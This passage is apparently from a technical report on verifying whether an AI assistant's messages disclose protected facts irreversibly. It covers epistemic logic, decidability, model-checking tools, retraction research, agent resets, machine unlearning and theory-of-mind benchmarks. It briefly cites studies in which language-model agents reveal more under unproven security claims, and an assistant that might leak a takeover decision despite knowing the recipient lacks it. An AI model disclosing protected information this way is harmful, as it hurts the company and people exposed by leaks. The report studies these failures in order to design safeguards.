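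Ammann mentions another kind of limit, an upper bound on the probability of a harmful outcome compared with doing nothing. For a disclosure, doing nothing means staying silent. If the company will publish the board's decision tomorrow morning, Ben will soon know it anyway. Telling him tonight is irreversible, but it can only add harm that comes from his knowing a few hours early, such as a purchase of shares before the market opens.

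## How hard is the classification to compute?

To classify a message, a verifier must check which statements are true afterwards, compare the old model with the new one, and sometimes search for a restoring sequence. The first two tasks are quick unless the models are very large. The search is much harder, and no program can complete it correctly in every case. But if any recipient has learned a protected fact, the verifier can label the message "irreversible" without searching.

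### Checking statements and comparing models

To check a sentence in a Kripke model, a program starts with the sentence's smallest parts and marks the worlds where each part is true. For "Ben knows that *p*", it marks every world from which all of Ben's links lead to worlds where *p* is true. The work is roughly proportional to the length of the sentence times the size of the model. Public announcements in the sentence add little work because they only make the model smaller.

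Sentences about other events can be much harder to check. An event model with two events can double the number of worlds, so a sentence about what Ben would know after 30 such messages may describe a model a billion times larger than the current one. *Comparing State-Representations for DEL Model Checking* (Behnke, Gattinger and colleagues, 2025) lists the known results. If a sentence mentions only public announcements, checking it takes polynomial time, which means the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size. For event models in general, the problem is PSPACE-complete. It needs only a polynomial amount of memory, but every known method can take exponential time.

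A verifier avoids most of this difficulty by processing one message at a time. With *n* worlds and *m* possible events, the product update produces at most *n* × *m* worlds, and the verifier can check ordinary preconditions by marking worlds, as before.

To check whether two finite models are bisimilar, a program lists all pairs of worlds, one from each model, that have the same plain facts. It crosses out a pair if either world has a link for some agent that no link from the other world matches, and repeats this until nothing changes. The models are bisimilar if the pair of actual worlds is still on the list. The program crosses out at least one pair in every round except the last, so this also takes polynomial time.

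For example, after the secret message to Ben, nothing matches his old link from *w* to *v*, so the program crosses out the pair of actual worlds in the first round.

To test whether purely epistemic events could restore the old state, the program checks only that every link in the old model has a match in the new one. This is the refinement test. If the company can also change some facts, the program can compare the models on the fixed facts alone. A failed comparison still rules out restoration, but a successful one no longer guarantees that restoration is possible. The verifier needs a search because the company can bring about only certain events, which may not include the one that would restore the state.

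### How models grow

These running times depend on the size of the model, which can grow exponentially with the number of facts. If *n* facts are independent and Ben and Carla know none of them, the model needs 2<sup>*n*</sup> worlds. If the assistant then privately confirms each fact to Ben, and Carla is never sure whether he received the message, each fact has three possibilities: it is true and Ben knows it, it is true and he doesn't, or it is false. The model then needs 3<sup>*n*</sup> worlds, no two of which are bisimilar.

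| Independent facts | Worlds at first | Worlds after a private message about each fact |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 59,049 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 3,486,784,401 |
| 30 | 1,073,741,824 | about 206 trillion |

Models can also keep growing forever with a fixed set of facts. *DEL-based Epistemic Planning* (Bolander, Charrier and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with two generals who want to attack an enemy at the same time. One sends a messenger to say that the attack is at dawn, and the other sends him back to confirm. The enemy may capture the messenger on any trip, so whoever sent him last does not know whether he arrived. The first model has two worlds, and each successful trip adds one more. The generals learn more and more about what the other knows, but the time of the attack never becomes common knowledge, so a program that tried longer and longer exchanges until it did would never stop.

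### Why the search may never end

Epistemic planning is the problem of finding a plan, a sequence of allowed events that leads from one epistemic state to a state where some goal is true. Bolander and Andersen, who introduced it in 2011, showed that whether a plan exists is undecidable in general, meaning that no program can answer correctly for every starting state, list of allowed events and goal. A program that tries all sequences in order of length will find a plan if one exists, but otherwise it may run forever.

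Klein and Rendsvig use repeated updates to simulate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. The machine has a tape divided into cells and a head that reads and writes one cell at a time according to fixed rules. In the Kripke model, a world represents each cell, and the links between neighbouring cells alternate between two agents. Extra worlds attached to a cell represent its contents. Sentences about what the agents consider possible can therefore describe a cell and its neighbours.

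A single event model contains the rules of a Turing machine. Its preconditions select the cells near the head, and the update changes their contents by adding or removing extra worlds. Applying the event model repeatedly runs the machine, even if no event changes any plain fact. Turing proved that no program can determine for every machine whether it will ever stop. A program that could always predict whether repeated updates will reach a given goal could also determine this, so no such program can exist.

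The plan existence problem is undecidable even without complicated events. Aucher and Bolander prove this in *Undecidability in Epistemic Planning* for purely epistemic events and two agents who always know what they do and do not know. In 2020, Bolander and colleagues left open the case in which events change no facts and preconditions contain at most one layer of "knows". Achilleos (2026) proved in *An Undecidability Proof for the Plan Existence Problem* that this case is also undecidable if there are at least two agents.

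The proof uses Post's correspondence problem, a puzzle that no program can solve in every case. Each block has one string of 0s and 1s written above another. The task is to line up blocks, with repeats allowed, so that the top and bottom rows spell the same string. In Achilleos's construction, some events add blocks by lengthening two chains of worlds, one for each row. Other events then delete the last symbol of both chains if the symbols match. A plan succeeds if it removes both chains completely, which happens only if the rows were the same.

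Ben's statement "I don't know whether the board accepted" has only one layer of "knows", so even a list of events that combines such simple statements with private messages can belong to an undecidable class.

These proofs concern plans that make a goal sentence true, whereas a verifier wants to return to an earlier state. Returning can be just as hard if some events can change facts. Take any planning problem and add an unrelated, replaceable fact *r* that no agent knows. Someone announces *r*. Suppose that one event can restore all the facts and everyone's uncertainty to what they were before the announcement, but only when the planning problem's goal is true, and that no other event changes *r* or makes anyone forget it. A restoring sequence then exists exactly if the planning problem has a solution. So a program that always recognised reversible disclosures could solve every such planning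 problem.

### Restrictions that make the search finite

Imitating a Turing machine requires both models that can grow without limit and preconditions that depend on neighbouring worlds. Planning is decidable if either is missing. If models cannot grow, there are only finitely many states to search. If preconditions and postconditions concern only plain facts, as in the generals' problem, there may be infinitely many states, but Bolander and colleagues show that a program can still decide whether a plan exists.

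Maubert and colleagues list the results for public events, and *A Gentle Introduction to Epistemic Planning* (2017) covers preconditions about plain facts:

| Allowed events | How hard is it to decide whether a plan exists? |
|---|---|
| Public announcements | NP-complete |
| Public events that may change facts | PSPACE-complete |
| Preconditions about plain facts, no changes of fact | PSPACE-complete |
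| Preconditions and postconditions about plain facts | decidable |
| Preconditions with one layer of "knows", no changes of fact, at least two agents | undecidable |

NP-complete means that a program can quickly check a proposed solution, but nobody knows a method that always finds one quickly.

Some of these restrictions also exclude most ways of restoring a state. If all preconditions concern plain facts and no event changes a fact, Sadzik's lemmas let the verifier return "irreversible" for a finite model without searching. Restricting preconditions to plain facts is more useful if events can change facts, because the company can then still draw a new door code.

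Searching only for public announcements is useful after a private event. Each announcement that has an effect deletes at least one world, so if the new model has *n* worlds, the verifier never has to consider more than *n* − 1 announcements in a row. When Carla wrongly suspected that Ben had heard about the board, the model had four worlds, so at most three announcements could matter, and the search would find that one is enough.

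Burigana, Felli and colleagues (2023), in *A Semantic Approach to Decidability in Epistemic Planning (Extended Version)*, restrict the agents' knowledge instead of the events. They add a commutativity axiom, under which, roughly, if Ben knows that Carla knows something, then Carla knows that Ben knows it. This makes planning decidable, but it excludes situations that a verifier of private messages must represent. For example, if Ben secretly watches Carla read the answer about the board, he knows that she knows it, but she doesn't know that he does.

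Bolander describes a search that ignores differences between states beyond a certain number of nested layers of "knows". If a plan has at most *u* steps, the preconditions have at most *c* layers and the goal has *o*, a limit of *cu* + *o* layers is enough to find the plan. But the bound on the running time is a tower of exponentials that gains a level with each extra layer. For two agents, three facts and a limit of two layers, the bound is on the order of 2<sup>256</sup>. Most searches may finish much sooner, but the bound is too large to be a useful guarantee.

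### What it costs to certify each label

A verifier can certify that telling Ben about the board is irreversible using only the models before and after the message. Certifying reversibility requires a restoring sequence, and there is no general rule for how long the verifier must search for one. Even checking a given sequence can be difficult, because the model may grow at every step. Bolander, Jensen and Schwarzentruber (2015), in *Complexity Results in Epistemic Planning*, prove that checking a proposed plan is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem solvable with polynomial memory.

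Treating every unfinished search as "irreversible" is cautious, but it causes false alarms. Suppose a misunderstanding takes six messages to clear up, but the verifier stops after checking all sequences of five. It will label the misunderstanding irreversible and may send a harmless message to a person for approval. Allowing sequences of six would remove this false alarm, but no fixed limit removes them all. The verifier checks for leaked protected facts first, so these false alarms affect only messages that leak no protected facts.

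### What existing tools can do

Programs do not have to list every world separately. *Symbolic Model Checking for Dynamic Epistemic Logic*, by van Benthem, van Eijck and colleagues, presents SMCDEL, which stores a list of facts, a formula that is true in exactly the possible worlds, and a list of the facts each agent can observe. It represents the formula as a binary decision diagram, a flowchart of yes-or-no questions in which identical parts appear only once. To model a private message, SMCDEL adds one new fact, "the message was sent", instead of a second copy of the model.

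SMCDEL took less than a second to work out how many announcements the children need in the muddy children puzzle with 40 children, all muddy. A full list of worlds for this puzzle would have about 1.1 trillion entries. DEMO-S5, an older program that does list the worlds, soon became too slow as the number of children grew.

Another benchmark resembles a disclosure check. Anne and Bob each hold three of seven cards, and Crow holds the seventh. Anne and Bob want to learn each other's cards through public announcements without letting Crow learn any of them. SMCDEL checked 1,290 possible announcements by Anne in 1.6 seconds and found that 102 were safe.

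These puzzles have a regular structure that suits decision diagrams. Behnke and colleagues show that for compact representations of this kind, even checking a sentence that mentions no events is PSPACE-complete. They also give an example of a short sentence that can need a huge diagram, "facts 1 and 31 are both true, or facts 2 and 32 are both true", and so on up to facts 30 and 60. A diagram that tests the facts in numerical order needs about two billion nodes. Their own algorithm needs only polynomial memory, but it can take exponential time.

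Planners must also choose among many sequences of actions. Briglia, Fabiano and Mariani (2025), in *Scaling Multi-Agent Epistemic Planning through GNN-Derived Heuristics*, point out that ten actions already give 10<sup>25</sup> sequences of 25 steps. Their planner, called deep, merges bisimilar worlds and skips states it has already visited. They compared a search that tries all shorter plans first with one in which a neural network estimates how far each state is from the goal.

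| | Plain search | Search with the neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Test problems solved within ten minutes | 61 of 66 | 59 of 66 |
| States examined | 242 | 64 |
| Time | 0.9 seconds | 1.0 seconds |
| Steps in the plan | 6 | 7 |

The last three rows are averages over the middle half of the results, for problems that both methods solved. The network reduced the number of states examined but saved no time, because evaluating each state took longer. In the slowest group of problems, plain search examined about 7,900 states and took 42 seconds.

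The network's estimates could help a verifier find a restoring sequence sooner, but they cannot show that none exists. Plain search failed to solve five of the 66 problems within ten minutes. A verifier with the same time limit would label a disclosure irreversible if its restoration problem were that hard, even if a restoring sequence existed.

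## Where would the classification be wrong about real recipients?

Even with unlimited computing time, a verifier could mislabel messages, because it only calculates how they would affect a modelled Ben. The modelled Ben sees everything that follows from what he knows, never forgets, and starts out with exactly the knowledge the verifier attributes to him. Where the real Ben differs, the verifier may miss a disclosure or report one that didn't happen.

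### Recipients who do not draw every conclusion

In a Kripke model, an agent who knows some sentences also knows everything that follows from them, because a consequence is true in every world where those sentences are true. Logicians call this logical omniscience. *Ignorance with(out) Grasping* (2026) traces the problem to Hintikka's 1962 book and notes that standard Kripke semantics assumes that agents are "perfect reasoners".

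This can make the verifier miss a disclosure. Suppose the company publishes the number 3,233 as part of an encryption key, and anyone who can split it into its two prime factors can read the company's messages. (Real keys use numbers with hundreds of digits.) The factors are 53 and 61 in every possible world, so in the model Ben knows them as soon as he knows the number. If the assistant tells him the factors, no world disappears and the test returns "no change", although he can now read the messages. The same happens with a mathematical proof, or with a recipe for a poison that a perfect reasoner could derive from published chemistry.

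The usual repair, which Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern proposed in the 1980s, gives each agent a list of the sentences it is aware of. An agent explicitly knows a sentence if the sentence is on its list and is true in every world the agent cannot rule out. The list need not contain everything that follows from the sentences on it. *A Representation of Explicit Knowledge and Epistemic Indistinguishability* (2025) continues this line of work.

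With such lists, telling Ben the factors adds a sentence to his list but doesn't change the worlds. The verifier can detect this if it counts two models as the same state only when their lists match too. The certificate can no longer name a world that Ben has newly ruled out, so it must instead show that the sentence was missing from his list before the message and is on it afterwards. The preservation proof still guarantees that the sentence stays true in all his worlds, but we must separately assume that he keeps it on his list.

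Other logics model reasoning one step at a time. Suppose Ben has read in one public document that the chairman would fly to Zurich on Friday only if the board had accepted, and in another that the chairman flew there on Friday. He is one step away from *p*, "the board accepted". A verifier could set a limit on the number of steps and check whether a message lets a recipient reach a conclusion like *p* within that limit when he couldn't before. A message that gives the factors of a large number could do this, because finding them may take more steps than any computer can perform, but checking them takes one multiplication.

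The limit is hard to choose. If the verifier credits Ben with too many steps before the message, it treats him as already knowing things he has not worked out and misses disclosures. If it credits him with too few steps afterwards, it misses conclusions he will reach. The cautious choice would be a low limit before the message and a high one after, but then even "Good morning" would seem to teach him something, because the extra steps alone would let him reach new conclusions.

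A message can also teach a method instead of a fact, which counts as a new skill in Liang and Wáng's logic. Their logic distinguishes two kinds of hint about methods. If the assistant says "some analysis of our public filings would reveal the decision", Ben knows that a suitable method exists. If it says "analyse the travel expenses", he knows that this particular method would work. The specification might allow the first hint and forbid the second.

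Standard models also assume that Ben has thought about every fact in question. Kubyshkina, Pereira and Petrolo (2025), in *Ignorance as an excuse, formally*, drop this assumption by using incomplete worlds, in which a sentence can be neither true nor false. In an example they take from Peels, a father gives his daughter a chocolate bar that a stranger has poisoned, and it has never occurred to him that the bar might be poisoned. If he had heard that someone was poisoning chocolate in the neighbourhood, he would have had to consider the possibility, although the news would not have told him whether this bar was poisoned. Their logic includes a rule for announcements that change this kind of ignorance, which matters for refusals to answer. For example, "We cannot comment on whether the board accepted the takeover offer" rules out nothing in the standard model, but it tells someone who had never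 heard of an offer that there may have been one.

### People forget, but not on request

People do not have perfect recall. Hermann Ebbinghaus, who tested his own memory for lists of nonsense syllables in the 1880s, found that he forgot quickly at first and then more slowly. He still relearned a list faster than he had first learned it, so some trace of it remained. If Ben hears the offered price once, he may be unable to state it a year later, and a verifier that assumes perfect recall would then have overestimated how long he would know it.

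The company cannot make him forget, however. It can only send a retraction. *The continued influence effect and situation models* describes a typical psychology experiment on retractions. Participants read an invented news report about a waterworks that shut down because of dead fish. The report first blames a company for dumping toxic chemicals, then states that there is no evidence against the company and that it complied with all standards. Participants still tend to agree that the company dumped the chemicals and should take responsibility.

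*Does explaining the origins of misinformation improve the effectiveness* explains that studies of corrections compare people who read a claim and its correction, the claim alone, or a report without the claim. The last group never received the claim, so its beliefs show what restoration would look like. People who read a correction typically rely on the claim less than those who read the claim alone, but often more than those who never read it. People who read the correction also remember the details of the report, so poor memory does not explain the result.

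The effect does not appear in every experiment. *Real-time processing of misinformation and its correction* reproduced it with new fictional news stories. But *Did he or didn't he?* tested how a retracted accusation affects people's impressions of a person, and its results were mixed. One experiment found a small effect, two found none, and the three combined were inconclusive.

Courts face the same problem when they ask jurors to disregard evidence. Schlegel and Sun (2025), in *Conditional Recall*, call the findings on jurors mixed. They report, without citing a study, that in experiments with hypothetical cases, exonerating evidence biased jurors towards acquittal but other evidence had no such influence.

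These results support the disclosure test's assumption that a retraction will not restore Ben's earlier beliefs. Conditions in the experiments also favoured retraction, since the correction was the final statement on the matter and nothing outside the story contradicted it. Ben, however, has heard something true and may find it confirmed elsewhere. The experiments measure inferences as well as beliefs, and a claim can influence the inferences of someone who accepts its correction. Ben might therefore meet the weakest standard, loss of the fact, and still act partly as if he knew it.

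*Real-time processing of misinformation and its correction* found that a retraction worked better when it explicitly repeated the original claim. But if the company repeats the claim in public, it also informs people who missed the first message.

The simplest repair is to define "irreversible" to mean only that no later message can take the knowledge away, which is true even though Ben may forget it in time. Forgetting makes little difference if the harm would come within days, and none if he has kept the email.

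### Recipients that can return to an earlier copy

An AI agent that reads a message usually holds it only as text in its working memory. If its operator saved a copy of the agent before it read the message, the operator can delete the current version and restart the saved one. The restored agent is exactly as it was before the message, so the verifier's label "irreversible" would be wrong for this recipient. The preservation proof does not apply to a reset, because a reset is not a message.

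Such resets could solve an old problem in economics. Buyers want to inspect information before they pay for it, but once they have seen it, they no longer need to. *Language Models Can Reduce Asymmetry in Information Markets* (Rahaman, Weiss et al., 2024) describes a simulated market in which AI buyers look for answers in 725 research papers. A buyer posts a question and a budget, and sellers respond with complete passages and prices. A language model reads the three most relevant passages and decides which to buy, then the system erases the rest from the buyer's memory. Buyers that could inspect passages before paying gave better answers. The sellers have to trust whoever runs the market, because its software does the erasing.

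Schlegel and Sun study the general case with an imaginary pill that makes a player forget chosen events. In their model, the player remembers taking the pill and the others see it happen. The pill therefore does not fully restore the earlier state, because everyone now knows that the player has forgotten something.

Recipients may themselves benefit from forgetting. In one of Schlegel and Sun's examples, a pharmacist sells a daily pill to the same customer on two days. If the pharmacist remembers the first sale, the customer may refuse to buy on the first day to avoid a higher price on the second. If the customer is equally likely to value a pill at any amount from 0 to 1 dollar, a pharmacist who remembers earns 45 cents on average over the two days, while one who forgets earns 50 cents.

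Stephenson, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *NDAI Agreements*, apply the idea to inventors who fear that investors will steal their inventions. Each side sends an AI agent into a trusted execution environment, which is hardware that outsiders cannot look into. If the agents agree on a price, the investor receives the invention and the inventor receives the money. Otherwise, the hardware deletes the session. Schlegel and Sun point out that this forgetting is difficult to make credible, since a computer could keep hidden copies.

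According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), this hardware encrypts a program's memory with keys that the host's operating system never holds. It also produces a signed record of the software loaded at launch, so that someone elsewhere can check what is running. This leaves several things to trust:

- The chips must work as their makers describe. The designers of *PAL\*M* (2026) trust Intel's processor and security module and NVIDIA's H100 chip, and they do not try to defend against physical attacks.
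- Nobody must have found a way in. The references in *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026) include attacks from 2025 and 2026 that tamper with the memory hardware, and one that extracts a root secret from an AMD processor using software alone.
- Outsiders must be able to judge the design. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) complains that NVIDIA's lack of transparency makes this difficult.

Stephenson and colleagues accept that such hardware sometimes fails and calculate how valuable a secret it can protect. They split the secret between several hardware providers, so that *k* of them would have to collude to steal it. Suppose each breach has a probability *d* of detection, and a provider that is caught pays a penalty C. Theft does not pay as long as the value of the secret is at most

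*k* × C × (1 − (1 − *d*)<sup>*k*</sup>) / (1 − *d*)<sup>*k*</sup>.

With three colluders, a 50% chance of detection and a penalty of $1 million, the limit is $21 million. Advance knowledge of a large takeover could be worth more.

A reset also does not undo the recipient's actions. In the inspection scheme of *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (2026), a buyer forgets the information it was offered and did not buy, but remembers its decisions. If an AI agent reads the board's minutes, buys shares and is then restored from an earlier copy, it still owns the shares and can ask itself why it bought them.

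The verifier could therefore add a "reversible by reset" result for AI recipients. The certificate would have to show that the saved copy is older than the message, that the reset covers every place the agent stores information, and that nothing the agent did or sent in the meantime reveals the protected fact.

### Knowledge in a model's weights

Resetting a model is harder once developers have trained it on the message, because the information then affects its weights, the numbers that determine its responses. Developers can restore weights saved before the training, but the model then loses everything else it has learned since. Or they can try machine unlearning, which means adjusting the weights to remove the message's influence while keeping the model's other abilities.

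Unlike restoring a saved copy, unlearning does not yet guarantee that a model has forgotten something. *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026), a January survey, concludes that selective forgetting is possible but that guaranteeing it remains an open problem. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) lists studies in which models revealed supposedly forgotten information when someone rephrased or translated a question. Further training on related material can also bring the information back, much as Ebbinghaus relearned his lists faster than he had first learned them. In August, *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2026) reported recovering such information without further training, using the scores a model assigns to possible next words.

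Many AI systems also keep information outside the weights, in searchable documents, stored memories or other agents. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) find in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* that testing the model alone cannot show that information is gone from all these places, or that later updates will not restore it. A verifier should therefore treat a disclosure as irreversible if unlearning is the only way to reverse it.

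### What recipients already know

Somebody has to supply the Kripke model of the recipients that the test starts from. If the model wrongly includes *p* in what Ben already knows, the verifier will let the assistant tell him *p*. If the model omits something he knows, the verifier may block the assistant from telling him that, even though he would learn nothing new. A language model could estimate Ben's knowledge from emails and calendars, and researchers have tested how well language models make this kind of estimate.

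Bawatneh, Sapkota and colleagues (2026), in *OmniToM*, gave ten models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, short stories with lists of what the characters believe. One of the models' tasks was to decide whether the information in each belief was private, shared between some characters or public. They were right 56% to 75% of the time, and most did worse on shared information than on the other two kinds. The reference answers came from another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose labels of all kinds matched those of human annotators 94% of the time on a small sample. Some models answered every ordinary question about a story correctly but assumed that a character knew about an event that happened while the character was absent. A verifier that made this mistake about Ben would miss a disclosure.

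Language models also often fail to identify what someone used to believe. In *Dynamic Theory of Mind as a Temporal Memory Problem*, Nguyen, Phan and Gonzalez (2026) tested six small or older models on conversations in which a speaker changes their mind. The models identified the speaker's current belief 64% of the time but the earlier one only 28% of the time, where guessing would give 25%. The verifier needs Ben's earlier state to show that he learned something new from a message, so it should save that state rather than have a language model reconstruct it.

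False beliefs cause a further problem, because models tend to confuse what someone believes with what is true. Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts*, gave ten open-weight models prompts of the form "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?" The right answer is always yes. With "believe", accuracy was 28 percentage points lower when X was false than when it was true. The gap was 50 points with "vaguely remember", but with "seriously doubt" accuracy was higher when X was false. Many models were checking whether X was true instead of reporting the belief. Telling them not to do this raised their accuracy on false claims from 48% to 81%, averaged over "believe" and three similar expressions.

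There are two reasons to expect better estimates. None of these tests includes the strongest models of late 2026. Also, in a study of 41 open-weight models by Trott and colleagues, cited in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026), larger models were more sensitive to what a character could know.

Language models also do much better when a program tracks the events. Yi, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks*, have a language model translate a story into a list of actions such as "move", "open" and "tell". An ordinary program then works out, action by action, who has seen and heard what, and the language model answers questions from that record. On FanToM, a test about conversations in which some participants miss parts, this raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's score from 41% to 79%, compared with 88% for people.

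The disclosure test divides the work similarly, with a program computing the product update, but the program depends on a correct translation. In one of Yi and colleagues' examples, the language model classified a kitchen cabinet as a place instead of an object, so the program rejected the action of opening it and recorded nothing that the person saw inside. A verifier that failed to record an email in this way would give no warning that its model of Ben was out of date.

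*DialToM* (2026) reports that recent studies found leading models can identify what people know and still fail to use this when predicting behaviour. An assistant might likewise recognise that Ben does not know about the takeover and mention it to him anyway, which is a reason to run the check in a separate program.

If the company is unsure what Ben already knows or believes, the verifier can run the test on several possible starting models and keep the most cautious result. This works as long as the list of models is short.

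### Outside knowledge, silence and forwarding

The list cannot cover everything Ben might know. Suppose he has heard that Monday's staff meeting will go ahead unless the board accepts the offer. The assistant tells him that the meeting is off, and he concludes that the board accepted. If the verifier's model doesn't link the meeting to the offer, the verifier finds no protected fact in the message.

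A verifier that allowed for all possible outside knowledge would have to block every message that told Ben anything new. Suppose the board did accept, and let *m* be any true message that Ben does not already know, even an unrelated one such as "the canteen has run out of soup". Then the sentence "if *m*, then the board accepted" is true, so Ben might know it, and in that case *m* reveals the decision. The company therefore has to decide which connections are plausible, and the certificate is only as reliable as that decision.

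People also draw conclusions from silence. The test can represent this if its event model includes the messages the recipient expected, but recipients may expect messages that nobody listed. Schlegel and Sun mention an economics result, due to Grossman and Milgrom, in which silence reveals everything. Suppose the offered price was 30, 40, 50 or 60 dollars, and the managers can prove the figure and want the staff to think it was high. If it was 60, they will publish it. Silence therefore means the price was at most 50, so managers with an offer of 50 will publish it too. The same reasoning applies to 40, and after that silence can only mean 30. As with the board's decision, the company can prevent this by giving the same reply in every case.

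Requests can reveal as much as answers. In Schlegel and Sun's example, an oil company wants to buy your house, so you can conclude that there is oil underneath. If the assistant asks Ben for the number of a mergers lawyer, the verifier should treat the question as a message with its own precondition.

Recipients can also pass a message on. If Ben forwards the assistant's email, the label "irreversible" is still correct for him, but the verifier's list of people who know the secret becomes incomplete. Labels that mark a disclosure as repairable are more likely to be wrong. Replacing the door code does not help if Ben sent the old one to a burglar who has already used it, and resetting an AI agent does not delete the summary it sent to another agent. The verifier could assume that everyone who receives a secret tells everyone they can write to. In most companies that means the whole staff,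 so the assumption is realistic only for some secrets. For the others, the company has to restrict or monitor forwarding.

### When every message is irreversible

The recipient of any message learns at least that somebody sent it, so even "Good morning" is irreversible under the strict standard of full restoration. Checking only a list of protected facts prevents most alarms over such trivial messages, but the company has to anticipate which facts will matter. If it lists the board's decision but omits the bidder's name, the assistant can reveal the bidder without raising an alarm. If it lists every fact that might matter, trivial messages will raise alarms again.

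A verifier could also measure how much a message teaches. The usual unit is the bit, and a message that leaves half of a set of equally likely worlds conveys one bit. In general, the number of bits is

log<sub>2</sub> (worlds before / worlds after).

For Ben, who at first considers all four combinations of decision and price equally likely, some of the earlier messages score as follows:

| Message | Worlds before | Worlds after | Bits | Ben's probability that the board accepted |
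|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The board accepted" | 4 | 2 | 1 | rises from 50% to 100% |
| "If the board accepted, the price was above 50 dollars" | 4 | 3 | 0.42 | falls from 50% to 33% |
| "The door code is 7314" | 10,000 | 1 | 13.3 | stays at 50% |
| "The door code is not 0000" | 10,000 | 9,999 | 0.0001 | stays at 50% |

The number of bits is a poor measure of harm. The door code conveys over 13 times as many bits as the board's decision, but the code is the only one of the two that the company can replace. The last column is closer to what the company cares about, but it makes the hint look harmless, or even helpful, because Ben now thinks an acceptance less likely. The same hint would still reveal the price when combined with the second hint. A useful limit would have to be set separately for each protected fact and apply to all messages together. It would also depend on estimates of how likely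 Ben considered each world at the start.

Bottazzi and Park (2026), in *Security awareness in LLM agents*, measure disclosure without modelling the recipient. They asked ten language models to play an inventor's agent, and another model rated how much of the invention each reply gave away, from 0 (nothing) to 1 (everything). This rating is much easier to apply than counting worlds, but it measures what a reply contains rather than what the reader learns from it.

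Their results also suggest that a wrong label could itself do harm. The agents' average score was 0.30 when their instructions said the environment was not secure, and 0.45 when the instructions said, without proof, that it was. When a security check then failed, the average score fell to 0.09, and all ten models revealed less than they had after the unproven claim. If agents respond in the same way to a verifier's labels, mistakenly calling a disclosure "reversible" would encourage them to reveal more.

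Irreversible disclosures are often good. When a doctor explains to Carla how to use her inhaler, the doctor wants her to still know it tomorrow. The classification only covers whether the company could take the knowledge back, so someone still has to judge whether it would want to.

Keeping quiet can also have permanent effects. Suppose the company's list of protected facts includes a chemical leak in a storeroom, and Carla is about to go in. The verifier classifies a warning as an irreversible disclosure of a protected fact, and silence as "no change". But if nobody warns her, she may suffer an injury that no later message can undo. The verifier makes this mistake because it compares only what Carla knows before and after the message, and leaves out what will happen to her without it. To correct this, the specification would also have to list facts that particular people need to learn by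 a certain time, and the verifier would have to treat a missed deadline as irreversible.
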